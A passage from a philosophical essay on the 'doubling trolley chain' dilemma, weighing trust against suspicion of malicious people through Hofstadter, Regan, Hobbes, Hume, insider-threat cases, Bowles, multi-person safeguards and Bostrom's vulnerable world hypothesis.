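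That result is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the doubling chain than it seems. Each of Hofstadter's friends earned more by defecting, whatever the others did, whereas in the chain, anyone who wants to save lives and is sure that the others will pass does better by passing than by pulling.

Hofstadter also describes a closer match, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter said he would obviously refrain. Wolf said he would push, because he didn't want to rely on the rationality of nineteen other people.

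In Wolf's game, someone who cares about the expected amount of money should refrain if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will. That condition is met if each of them has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. Trusting the others can therefore make sense even if they are quite unreliable, because pushing, the safe option, pays only a tenth as much as the best outcome. In the chain, however, the loss from misplaced trust can be billions of times as large as the loss from pulling at the start.

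Hofstadter also used Wolf's game to describe what he called *reverberant doubt*. A player suspects that one of the others might waver, and so starts to waver too. The player then realises that everyone else has probably had the same thought, which makes a push much more likely and gives everybody a better reason to push. A tiny doubt can grow this way until nearly all of them push, and quick thinkers may do so sooner than slow ones. Preventive pullers in the chain could talk themselves into killing by the same reasoning. But Wolf's players all choose at once, whereas the last person in the chain has nobody left to doubt. If everyone knows that the last few people want to save lives, the doubt can't start with them.

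Hofstadter's reasoning doesn't cover malicious people, because they don't share the others' goal. A malicious person in 34th place may follow the argument and use it to predict that the 33 people before them will pass. The others can be superrational and still take this risk into account. If they assume a malice rate of 1% and choose one policy for all of them, pulling at the first turn leads to far fewer expected deaths than always passing. The reasoning that supports universal passing among similar people then supports killing the first captive.

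Trust is safer where a few defectors can't ruin everything, as one person who pulls can in the doubling chain. In a grimmer game that Hofstadter describes, twenty people again face buttons, and anyone who pushes has a 10% chance of dying. If *N* people refrain, each of them has a 1 in *N*^2 chance of dying. Refraining is safer as long as at least three others refrain, since four people would each face a risk of 1 in 16. Up to sixteen of the twenty can therefore push, and refraining is still the safer choice for the rest.

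### Doing one's part with whoever else will

The philosopher Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) develops a theory that responds directly to people who won't cooperate. It starts from two demands that utilitarians find equally compelling. Each individual should produce the best consequences they can in their circumstances, and any group should produce the best consequences it can by acting together. Individuals can meet the first demand while their group fails the second. If all 34 people intend to pull, the first person meets the individual demand by killing one captive instead of letting the second kill two, even though the group could have saved everyone.

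Regan wanted a theory to be *adaptable*. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2010) explains that the people who follow an adaptable theory, however many they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. A rule such as "do what would be best if everybody did it" isn't adaptable, because it can give terrible results when only one person follows it. Regan also proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it only tells people which outward act to choose, such as pulling or not pulling, and ignores how they arrive at the choice.

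In Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, people first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. They then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with a similar idea. Harrod thought conscientious people should ask, before taking part in a common practice, whether it would still do enough good if only conscientious people took part.

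If all 34 people are willing to cooperate, the first step includes everyone and the second has them all pass. Nobody kills out of fear that another well-meaning person will kill first, which is the best result that trust can offer in the chain. If the 20th person is malicious and would pull, the group shrinks to 33, and its best plan is for the first person to kill one captive, because passing would lead to 524,288 deaths. Regan's theory was meant to explain cooperation, but here it requires one cooperator to kill and the others to agree.

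The first person also can't carry out the first step, because the standard chain allows no contact with the others. Regan says his main concern is theory, not practice, and he judges a theory by what happens when people actually do what it requires. The first person can therefore know that the theory requires passing if everyone later is willing to cooperate, and killing if someone later would otherwise murder more people, without knowing which is the case. Even with Regan's two steps, the first person still needs to estimate the malice rate.

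### What people will do and what they could do

Philosophers have debated a related question about a single person's future conduct. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, someone else would review the book.

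*Possibilists* say that Procrastinate should accept, since the best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and only his own laziness prevents it. *Actualists* say that he should decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter, who defended actualism, granted that he ought to both accept and write the review, but denied that this implies he ought to accept.

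The same issue arises when one person makes all 34 choices in the doubling chain. Suppose this person would lose their nerve at the 20th turn and kill 524,288 people. An actualist says they should kill one captive at the start. A possibilist finds this outrageous, because the person can keep passing, and their own future wrongdoing shouldn't make it permissible to kill now. In Opper's poll on this variant, 11 of 14 models voted to pass at every turn. One chose the option of passing and later changing its mind, which is very close to Procrastinate's problem.

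Applying the debate to a chain of strangers goes beyond Jackson and Pargetter's example, in which Procrastinate can write the review if he chooses to. The first person in the chain can't make the 20th person pass, so an ordinary possibilist can treat the strangers' future choices as part of the circumstances and agree with an actualist that the first person should respond to what those strangers will probably do.

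To support passing whatever the strangers are likely to do, possibilism has to become a view about groups, on which each person should do their part in the best course open to all 34 of them. In the chain, that course is for everyone to pass. This collective version has some appeal, because someone who follows it treats the strangers as people who can do the right thing, and doesn't sacrifice the first captive just because one of them might be wicked. Actualists can reply that the people on the later tracks aren't helped by the fact that a murderer could have acted differently.

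Actualism can favour passing. If everyone later in the chain would in fact pass, an actualist thinks that the first person ought to pass too, and at a malice rate of 1% there is a 72% chance that this is so. But the remaining 28% chance is enough that anyone trying to minimise expected deaths would pull. A collective possibilist would pass whether or not the others would, even if the second person had announced a plan to kill the next two captives. Someone who passes in those circumstances is acting on a belief about their own duty rather than on trust in the others, as are people who refuse to kill whatever they expect the rest of the chain to do.

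## The case for treating everyone as possibly malicious

Trusting the others works only if none of them wants to kill, and the person at the lever can't find out whether any of them does. Some people conclude that it is safest to treat every stranger in the line as a possible murderer. People follow the same rule about strangers when they lock their front doors, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to pull the lever.

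### Hobbes and the wicked few

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1651), starts from the principle that people will distrust and dread one another unless a power they all fear restrains them. He expected readers to deny this, and answered that they already act as if it were true. Countries at peace with their neighbours still post soldiers on the border. Even in well-governed states, people carry swords when they travel, shut their doors against their fellow citizens and lock their chests against their own servants.

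Hobbes argued that suspecting everyone doesn't imply that everyone is wicked by nature. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "we cannot distinguish them", so even the most honest person has to suspect others and guard against them. He also denied that anyone is born wicked. A small child who hits his parents when they refuse him something isn't wicked, because he can do no real harm and is too young to have duties. An adult who still behaves this way is wicked, and Hobbes describes him as more or less a child who has grown strong.

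Hobbes's argument assumes only that harmful people exist and that they look like everybody else. Both assumptions hold in the standard chain if there is any malice at all. But Hobbes never mentions how many wicked people there are, and taken literally, his argument would support the same precautions whether they were one in ten or one in ten billion.

Suppose that one passer-by in 10,000 would rob an unlocked house and that 300 different people walk past it in a year. The chance that at least one of them is a thief is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. Over fifty years, with new passers-by every year, it rises to about 78%. A lock costs little, so the householder would be right to buy one even if the proportion of thieves were several times lower.

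Pulling the lever is very different from locking a chest, because it kills a captive whom nobody suspects of anything, while a locked chest inconveniences the servants who might have opened it. Hobbes says honest people must not only suspect others and take heed, but also anticipate and subjugate them. In the chain, anticipating a murderer means killing whoever is on the track. Hobbes's own remedy for mutual fear was a common power strong enough to restrain everyone, which the chain doesn't have.

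### Hume's knaves

A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a similar rule for people who design governments in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). They should suppose every man to be a knave who pursues only his private interest, and arrange government so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise citizens are protected only by the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considered no protection at all. Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, later borrowed Hume's phrase about knaves.

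Hume admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be true in politics when it is "false in fact", and he gave two explanations. First, people are more honest in private life than in public life, because someone who does a shabby thing for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore its opponents. Second, an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole body acts as though none of them cared about the public.

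Hume's conclusion applies to the chain because one malicious person is enough to cause harm there, whereas knaves in a senate need a majority. Neither of his explanations applies, because the chain's members belong to no party and take no votes.

However, a knave in Hume's sense is greedy and ambitious, but does not necessarily want strangers dead. Suppose that all 34 people are knaves who care only about themselves, and that everyone knows it. The 34th person would gain nothing by killing everybody else on Earth and would lose everything that other people provide, so that person passes. By backward induction, nobody earlier is in danger or has a selfish reason to pull, so a chain of known knaves is safe.

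Knaves, who care only about their own lives, have a reason to pull once they suspect that somebody in the line is malicious. Anyone who passes may end up on a later track, and a knave would pull to remove even a tiny risk of dying there. Hume's method could deter knaves with a punishment for pulling. It works less well on someone who wants to kill for the sake of killing, unless their fear of the punishment is stronger.

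Hume also addressed his maxim to the people who write the rules. By his standard, the chain is a very bad constitution, because everyone's life depends on the goodwill of the person at the lever. That is a good reason to redesign the chain, but the first person cannot.

### When organisations trust their own people

Hobbes and Hume argued in general terms, while *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which organisations came to harm because they trusted their own members. The guide is for managers of nuclear facilities but also draws on cases from armies, banks, casinos, drug manufacturers and intelligence agencies. Its first lesson is never to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Casinos and diamond mines expect some of their workers to steal, but organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite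 are more likely to make this mistake, partly because they keep praising their own people's loyalty.

Their main example is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 she ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats followed, and officials put more guards around her house. The officer in charge of her security later said his team had prepared for an attack from outside and hadn't imagined one from within the house. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her home. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. One had recently joined her guard, and the other was a long-serving bodyguard and her favourite.

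The extra guards made it harder for an outsider to reach Gandhi, but each was also another armed person close to her. If every guard independently has the same small chance of being an assassin, doubling the number of guards nearly doubles the chance that at least one is an assassin. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards carried out 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

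They conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule their security staff for personal or political reasons. That seems too simple here. Gandhi had a serious reason to resist the officials' proposal, which would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion. A precaution that applied to all her guards would have avoided that insult, although it would still have had to stop two men working together. Such conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes in the same database.

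Other cases in the guide involve people who weren't malicious. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers cooperated. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves had kidnapped the managers' families. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who apparently wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and may not have meant to kill anyone. The doubling chain has a similar figure, the preventive puller, who has a far better motive but kills on purpose.

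The guide includes these cases because something went wrong in them, so they show that such betrayals happen but not how often. Bunn and Sagan themselves say that serious insider problems are relatively rare, and they justify precautions by the size of the possible harm.

### Can we really not tell them apart?

Hobbes's premise that the wicked are indistinguishable from everyone else is too strong for people who work together for years. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had worried their supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Nidal Hasan, the American army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombers in front of his peers and superiors for years, while his superiors kept giving him good written reviews.

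Such signs are much clearer in hindsight. The 97% figure describes only people who turned out to be saboteurs, and a manager also needs to know how many harmless employees cause the same worries. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company has 10,000 employees, one of them will become a saboteur, and 5% of the rest also behave in ways that concern their colleagues. The manager then has about 500 harmless suspects and one future saboteur. It might be sensible to watch all of them, but the manager shouldn't believe that any particular suspect is the saboteur.

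People in the doubling chain know even less, though they learn something from the chain having reached them. Suppose the 25th person initially thought malice rates of 1% and 10% were equally likely. If malicious people pull at the first opportunity and everybody else passes, the chance of 24 passes in a row is about 79% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. That person should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 9%.

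Good behaviour early on is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness if malicious people are patient, because they would have behaved well at first too. A long record of good behaviour has the same weakness in ordinary organisations. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian plant for many years and had his employer's trust when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

### What suspicion does to decent people

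There would be no reason not to suspect everyone if suspicion had no drawbacks, but the philosopher Philip Pettit (1996) argued in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* that it can have serious ones. He accepted that people are broadly self-interested, but thought they want social acceptance as well as money, and often do the decent thing without working out whether it benefits them.

Pettit called a system *deviant-centred* if it is designed around the worst people and meant to make obedience serve their interests. A *complier-centred* system is designed around people who would behave well anyway and is meant to preserve their reasons for doing so. A threat meant for knaves can make honest people feel accused and lead them to calculate what they can get away with. Pettit would therefore first try to screen people and remove temptations. Where penalties are necessary, he would choose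 ones that a decent person could accept as reasonable, and keep the severe ones for people on whom nothing milder had worked.

Answering a first offence with a warning is attractive where a community can survive a few offences and learn from them. A tax office, for example, can send a polite letter before it sends an inspector. In the chain, a warning would come too late, because the first offence kills the people on the track.

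Some experimental evidence supports Pettit's worry. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) set up a game between a principal, who resembles an employer, and an agent, who resembles an employee. The agent chose how much to produce. Producing was costly to the agent and benefited the principal, so an agent who cared only about money would produce nothing. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was low, medium or high in different versions of the experiment.

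A principal facing a selfish agent always does better by imposing a minimum level of performance. But most agents reduced their performance when the principal imposed one. Those who reacted badly mostly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents who would otherwise have given nothing still had to give something, so the overall effect depended on how strict the minimum was.

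It also depends on how many agents are selfish. Let *q* be the share of agents who would produce nothing if left free, *m* the minimum, and *d* the amount by which the other agents cut their production when the principal imposes it. Control then pays if

*q* × *m* > (1 − *q*) × *d*

If the minimum is 10 units and control makes willing agents produce 5 fewer (both figures are invented), control raises average production only when more than a third of agents are selfish. Designing for knaves is therefore a mistake in this game if knaves are rare, but their rarity is much less reassuring in the doubling chain, where one malicious person can kill billions.

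Later experiments reproduced the loss from control and found conditions that reduce it. In one, the loss disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties, not just the agent. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* added an investor to the game and let the principal limit how generously the agent could repay the investor. Control still caused a loss even though principal and agent now had the same financial interests, but the loss was smaller when an impersonal rule imposed the restriction. People seem to resent a precaution less when it doesn't single them out.

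### Whether a constitution for knaves produces knaves

In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2008) disputed the assumption that incentives simply add to people's existing moral motives. In a few of the 41 experiments he reviewed, incentives strengthened those motives, but in most they weakened them.

Bowles's best-known example comes from six day-care centres in Haifa, which introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. The share of late pickups doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents were still late just as often. Bowles suggests that the fine had turned lateness from a breach of duty into something parents could buy, though he acknowledges other possible explanations.

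In another experiment, villagers in Colombia who depended on a local forest played a game about how much to take from a shared resource. At first they took an amount roughly midway between what was best for the group and what was best for a selfish individual. The experimenters then let the members of some groups talk to one another, and these groups took less, although nobody could make a binding promise. Other groups faced monitoring and a fine for taking too much. They obeyed at first, but by the last three rounds they behaved almost entirely selfishly. The fine was too small to make full obedience profitable, so the experiment is stronger evidence against weak penalties than against penalties in general.

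Bowles gives four explanations for results like these:

- An incentive can suggest that a situation calls for self-interest, as a price does.
- Over time it can change what people want. In one experiment, players who had experienced an effective incentive later contributed 26% less to a common fund than players who never had it.
- It can take away the sense of acting freely.
- It can reveal that whoever set the incentive distrusts the people subject to it.

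UCTV's *Is it Time to Rethink the Idea of the Amoral Economic Man?* summarises a later talk in which Bowles argued that policies that treat everyone as amoral can make people more amoral. Defenders of Hume's maxim reply that politics corrupts people under any constitution, and that firm constraints give virtue a better chance. Some of Bowles's own evidence also complicates his argument. In a comparison of fifteen small societies, people who dealt more with markets made fairer offers to strangers, although markets depend heavily on self-interest.

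People in the experiments became less generous or less punctual, but someone who feels insulted by a safeguard is still very unlikely to commit murder. Resentment might matter more in a workplace. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. They add that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to more serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

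Precautions can also fail because there are too many of them. At a weapons site in Tennessee in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences to a building full of weapons-grade uranium. A new alarm system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

### Belief, probability and precaution

People arguing about suspicion often confuse what someone believes about a person with what they do to guard against that person. If the malice rate is 1%, the first person in the chain should believe that the second is harmless, since this is 99% likely, and should also assign a 1% probability to the second being malicious. Assigning that probability isn't a milder form of believing that the second person is a murderer, and it doesn't single them out, because the same probability applies to everyone else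 in the chain.

A precaution can make sense even against something one believes won't happen. Most people who buy fire insurance think their house won't burn down this year. Bunn and Sagan likewise say that measures against insider theft are needed even if a manager thinks all the employees are probably trustworthy. Hobbes was therefore a little quick to treat locked doors as proof that people privately distrust everybody, since a lock shows only that its owner thinks the risk is large enough to justify buying one.

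Other people can't see the reasoning behind a precaution, however. A principal who sets a minimum may be almost sure that the agent is generous, but many agents will still take it as an insult. This damage is a real cost even when the distrust behind it is imaginary. A precaution therefore pays if

probability of harm × harm averted > cost of the precaution + damage to trust

If the precaution changes how people behave, it may also change the probability of harm. It is then safer to compare the total expected harm with and without the precaution.

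Consider an invented museum with 50 employees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing objects worth £2 million. The chance that somebody does so in a given year is about 0.5%, and the expected annual loss is about £10,000. The director is considering a rule that nobody may enter the storeroom alone, which would prevent 80% of thefts and take up £3,000 of staff time a year. She can apply it to everyone, including herself, and explain it as routine, or she can introduce it with a speech about thieves on the staff, which would offend people so much that each employee would become twice as likely to steal. All the figures in the table are invented or follow from invented ones.

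| Yearly amount | Routine rule | Rule with accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected theft without the rule | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Expected theft with the rule | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Expected loss averted | £8,000 | £6,000 |
| Staff time | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Goodwill lost | £2,000 | £7,500 |
| Net result | £3,000 gain | £4,500 loss |

The director has no reason to believe any particular employee is a thief, since each is 99.99% likely to be honest in a given year. The rule is worth having anyway, as long as she doesn't introduce it as an accusation.

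### The lever as a precaution

Pulling the lever also passes this test. At a malice rate of 1%, the first person would avert 126 million expected deaths by killing one person. But this is the argument from expected deaths again, and calling the pull a precaution doesn't address the objection that killing the captive is wrong. The museum's employees lose a little time and can complain or resign, whereas the captive is killed to protect other people from somebody else's possible crime.

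Someone who refuses to kill can therefore support every harmless safeguard against malicious people and still not pull the lever. Even people who go only by expected deaths need more than suspicion to justify killing, since near the end of the chain they would pass the decision on despite strongly suspecting the people after them.

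## The case for changing the chain

All the answers so far concern what a person should do under the chain's rules. Another answer is that the rules themselves are wrong, because they let one person decide whether everybody on the track dies. People who take this view worry less about how many people are malicious than about how many would have to act together before anyone died.

### One person, two people or a majority

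Suppose ten people control a dangerous machine. Each is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the others, and people who aren't malicious never use it. The machine works only if at least *k* of the *n* people agree. The chance of harm is then the sum, for every *j* from *k* up to *n*, of

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. If one person is enough, the sum reduces to the familiar 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If two must agree, a lone malicious person can do nothing, so that case drops out as well:

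1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If *p* is 1% and the chain has ten people, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The chance of exactly one is 9.1%, and the chance of two or more is 0.43%. A majority is at least six people, and there are 210 ways to choose six out of ten, so the chance of a malicious majority is about 210 × 0.01^6 × 0.99^4, or 1 in 4.9 billion.

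Adding members raises the risk under some rules more than others. With a hundred people, the chance of harm rises to 63% if anyone can act alone and to 26% if any two can act together, but under majority rule it becomes too small to matter. The risk also depends on whether any two members can act together or only two particular ones. Two named people are both malicious with probability 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, but a group of ten contains 45 pairs, so the risk is higher if any pair can act.

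In the next table, there is a group at every lever of the standard chain. Malicious people pull whenever the rule allows it, and everyone else passes.

| Who has to agree to pull | Chance of a killing at any one turn | Expected deaths if the first group passes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, as in the standard chain | 1% | 126 million |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | 74 million |
| Any two of ten | 0.43% | 64 million |
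| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.7 million |
| At least six of ten | 1 in 4.9 billion | 3.5 |
| All of six | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |

Letting any one of ten people pull the lever lowers the expected deaths only because the killing tends to come early, and the chance that somebody dies rises from 28% to 96%. Even with a committee of ten deciding by majority at every lever, passing leads to 3.5 expected deaths, so someone who only wants to minimise that number would still want the first committee to kill the captive. Requiring six people to agree unanimously is enough to make passing the better choice by that measure.

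Requiring agreement has a drawback when the machine is sometimes useful. If *k* of *n* people must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it, so if a fire brigade needed unanimous agreement to respond to a fire, a single malicious person could stop it. This drawback hardly exists in the chain, because the only reason to pull a lever is to prevent a later pull. The best reform is therefore to remove the levers, since there would be nothing to prevent if no one could pull.

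### When people don't act independently

These figures assume that one person's malice tells us nothing about anyone else's. In practice, malicious people recruit each other, and they also threaten, bribe or deceive colleagues who aren't malicious. Let *c* be the chance that a second person goes along with a malicious first person for any such reason, including not paying attention. The chance that both members of a pair agree to do harm, with the first of them taking the lead, is then

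*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

At a malice rate of 1%, adding a second person who never gives in reduces the risk a hundredfold. If one in ten gives in, the reduction is only about ninefold, and if everyone does, there is no reduction.

Collusion does the most damage to the rules that look safest. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, such as a shared ideology or a gang that has kidnapped their families, turns all ten committee members at once. The risk under the two-person rule rises only from 0.43% to 0.44%. Under majority rule, it rises from 1 in 4.9 billion to about 1 in 10,000, roughly half a million times as high, and the expected deaths in the chain go back up from 3.5 to about 1.7 million.

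Past a certain point, choosing committee members who have little in common helps more than adding members. Pairing people at random on the day also helps, since two conspirators can't count on working the same shift. Neither measure protects against a belief that everyone in the organisation shares.

### When everyone means well

Giving many people the power to act alone is dangerous even if all of them are decent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles anyway. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other settlers could have done the same, and only one had to think it was a good idea.

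In their model, each person misjudges a project's value by a random amount, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. One person wrongly approves of a harmful project, whose true value *V* is negative, with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* people does is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

When anyone can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. This holds even if the errors don't lean towards optimism and the average estimate is quite accurate. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overrated the prize.

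Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving. The table compares ten such people with the ten from before, who never make mistakes but each have a 1% chance of being malicious.

| Rule for ten people | Harm through honest mistakes | Harm through malice |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 82% | 9.6% |
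| Any two can act | 49% | 0.43% |
| Six must agree | 0.19% | 1 in 4.9 billion |

A two-person rule does much less against mistakes than against malice, because mistakes of this size are much more common. But people who are mistaken can change their minds when they hear what the others think, while a malicious person in the same discussion learns only how to sound reasonable. Advice and good habits can therefore reduce honest errors, but stopping malice requires a safeguard that works whatever the decision-maker believes.

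For cases where everyone is acting for the common good, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this. The group can share its information and talk. If that is impossible, each person can assume that their estimate of the project's value is the highest in the group and revise it accordingly. In one version of the model, someone in a group of four should act only if their initial estimate is a standard deviation above zero. Or people can keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do, a policy with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but nobody would accept that rule. A majority vote works well.

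The curse also applies to projects that any one person can spoil. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. The doubling chain is such a project, since everybody survives only if everybody passes. A preventive puller has better intentions than the giantess but the same power to spoil the outcome, so the person who thinks worst of the others decides for all of them.

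The model doesn't fit the chain exactly, because it gives a project the same value whoever carries it out, whereas pulling kills twice as many people at each turn as at the one before. But this difference strengthens the case for restraint, because the first person has the best reason to pull, judged by expected deaths, and that reason gets weaker at every later turn. A tenth person tempted to pull should notice that nine people before them had a better reason and still passed. Those nine passes are little evidence of whether a murderer is waiting further on, but they suggest that most people either reject the argument for pulling or think malice is very rare.

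An obvious objection is that conformity would have prevented much of what we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the rest. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include the public, who might have sided with Ellsberg. This is a bit convenient, since whoever chooses the voters can usually get the result they want. Their best point is that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction. Even so, Ellsberg's example gives little support to somebody who wants to kill a captive on their own judgment.

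### When thousands of people hold a lever

Committees work only if somebody can control who gets near the machine. As that control weakens, more people can end civilisation. In Sotos's model, civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, where *E* is the number of people or states with the means to end it and *P* is each one's yearly chance of doing so, so doubling *E* halves the median. Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending civilisation must be no more than about 1 in 2,900. If 10,000 people had the same power, each one's chance would have to be 5,000 times smaller, or about 1 in 14 million.

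The number of people with access may also grow. If it rises by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

Sotos's *P* covers every reason for using the technology, including greed, stupidity, mental illness and accident, so his model doesn't separate malice from error. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that people don't influence one another. He says that replacing the single value of *P* with a spread around the same average would make the results worse. That is true if *P* varies from person to person, since a single person who is certain to act ends civilisation at once. But if everyone has the same *P* and its value is unknown, the possibility that it is very low raises the chance of long survival.

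Societies can lengthen the survival time by lowering either number. A good defence against the technology lowers *E*, because fewer people could get past it. Lowering *P* is harder, and Sotos says nobody knows whether anything short of perfect surveillance could bring it to zero.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom seriously considers that kind of surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. To show how lucky humanity was in the 20th century, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home with ordinary materials.

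His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when the stakes are high. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

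The apocalyptic residual resembles the malicious people in the chain, and Bostrom doubts that shrinking it would help much. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given technology would need before it devastated the world. If that number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, the range contains about 13 doublings, and halving the residual helps only if the number falls in the one doubling between the residual's new size and its old size.

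Bostrom therefore turns to policing and government. In a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need a global authority strong enough to prevent wars fought with dangerous technologies and to deal with any country that refused to monitor its own citizens. Bostrom thinks these powers would have to exist before the danger became visible, because there might be only days to react. He also mentions milder measures that protect against fewer dangers, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving risky equipment to a few closely monitored providers.

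The main criticism, which Bostrom also raises, is that malicious people could take over the surveillance system itself. He quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it came under the control of people who misused it out of panic or malice. He adds that a captured world government might never allow another chance to replace it. He argues that the benefits give a reason for stronger powers that other debates overlook, but he doesn't claim that they outweigh these dangers.

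The arithmetic of the ten-person group also applies to successive rulers. Suppose one person at a time heads the system for ten years, and each has a 1% chance of being a tyrant. Over a century, the chance of at least one tyrant is 9.6%. The real chance is probably higher, since people who want to dominate others would try hard to get the job. Bostrom's scenario includes close supervision of the officers who watch the recordings, but that is little protection against whoever supervises the supervisors. A committee would help, unless people of one party or creed appointed all its members.

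A supporter can answer that a 9.6% risk of tyranny is better than near-certain devastation. This is fair if the hypothesis is true and milder measures would fail. If the hypothesis is false, the world will have guarded against threats that didn't exist by building the most dangerous instrument of power in history.

### Two people in the cockpit

Real safeguards are rarely as simple as the formulas, as a rule that airlines adopted in 2015 shows. On 24 March that year, a Germanwings airliner was flying over France when the captain left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, according to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) from BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He didn't answer air traffic controllers, the door buzzer or several minutes of knocking. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, and all 150 people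 on board died.

The captain couldn't get back in because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. The doors were meant to protect pilots from passengers, but this one kept out everyone who might have stopped the co-pilot. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators still considered an attack from outside the cockpit to be the greater risk and didn't recommend changing the doors.

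The co-pilot may not have been malicious in the sense used here. The BEA concluded that he had a psychiatric disorder, possibly a psychotic depressive episode. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reported that a doctor had recommended hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. A cockpit safeguard has to work whether a pilot is malicious or ill.

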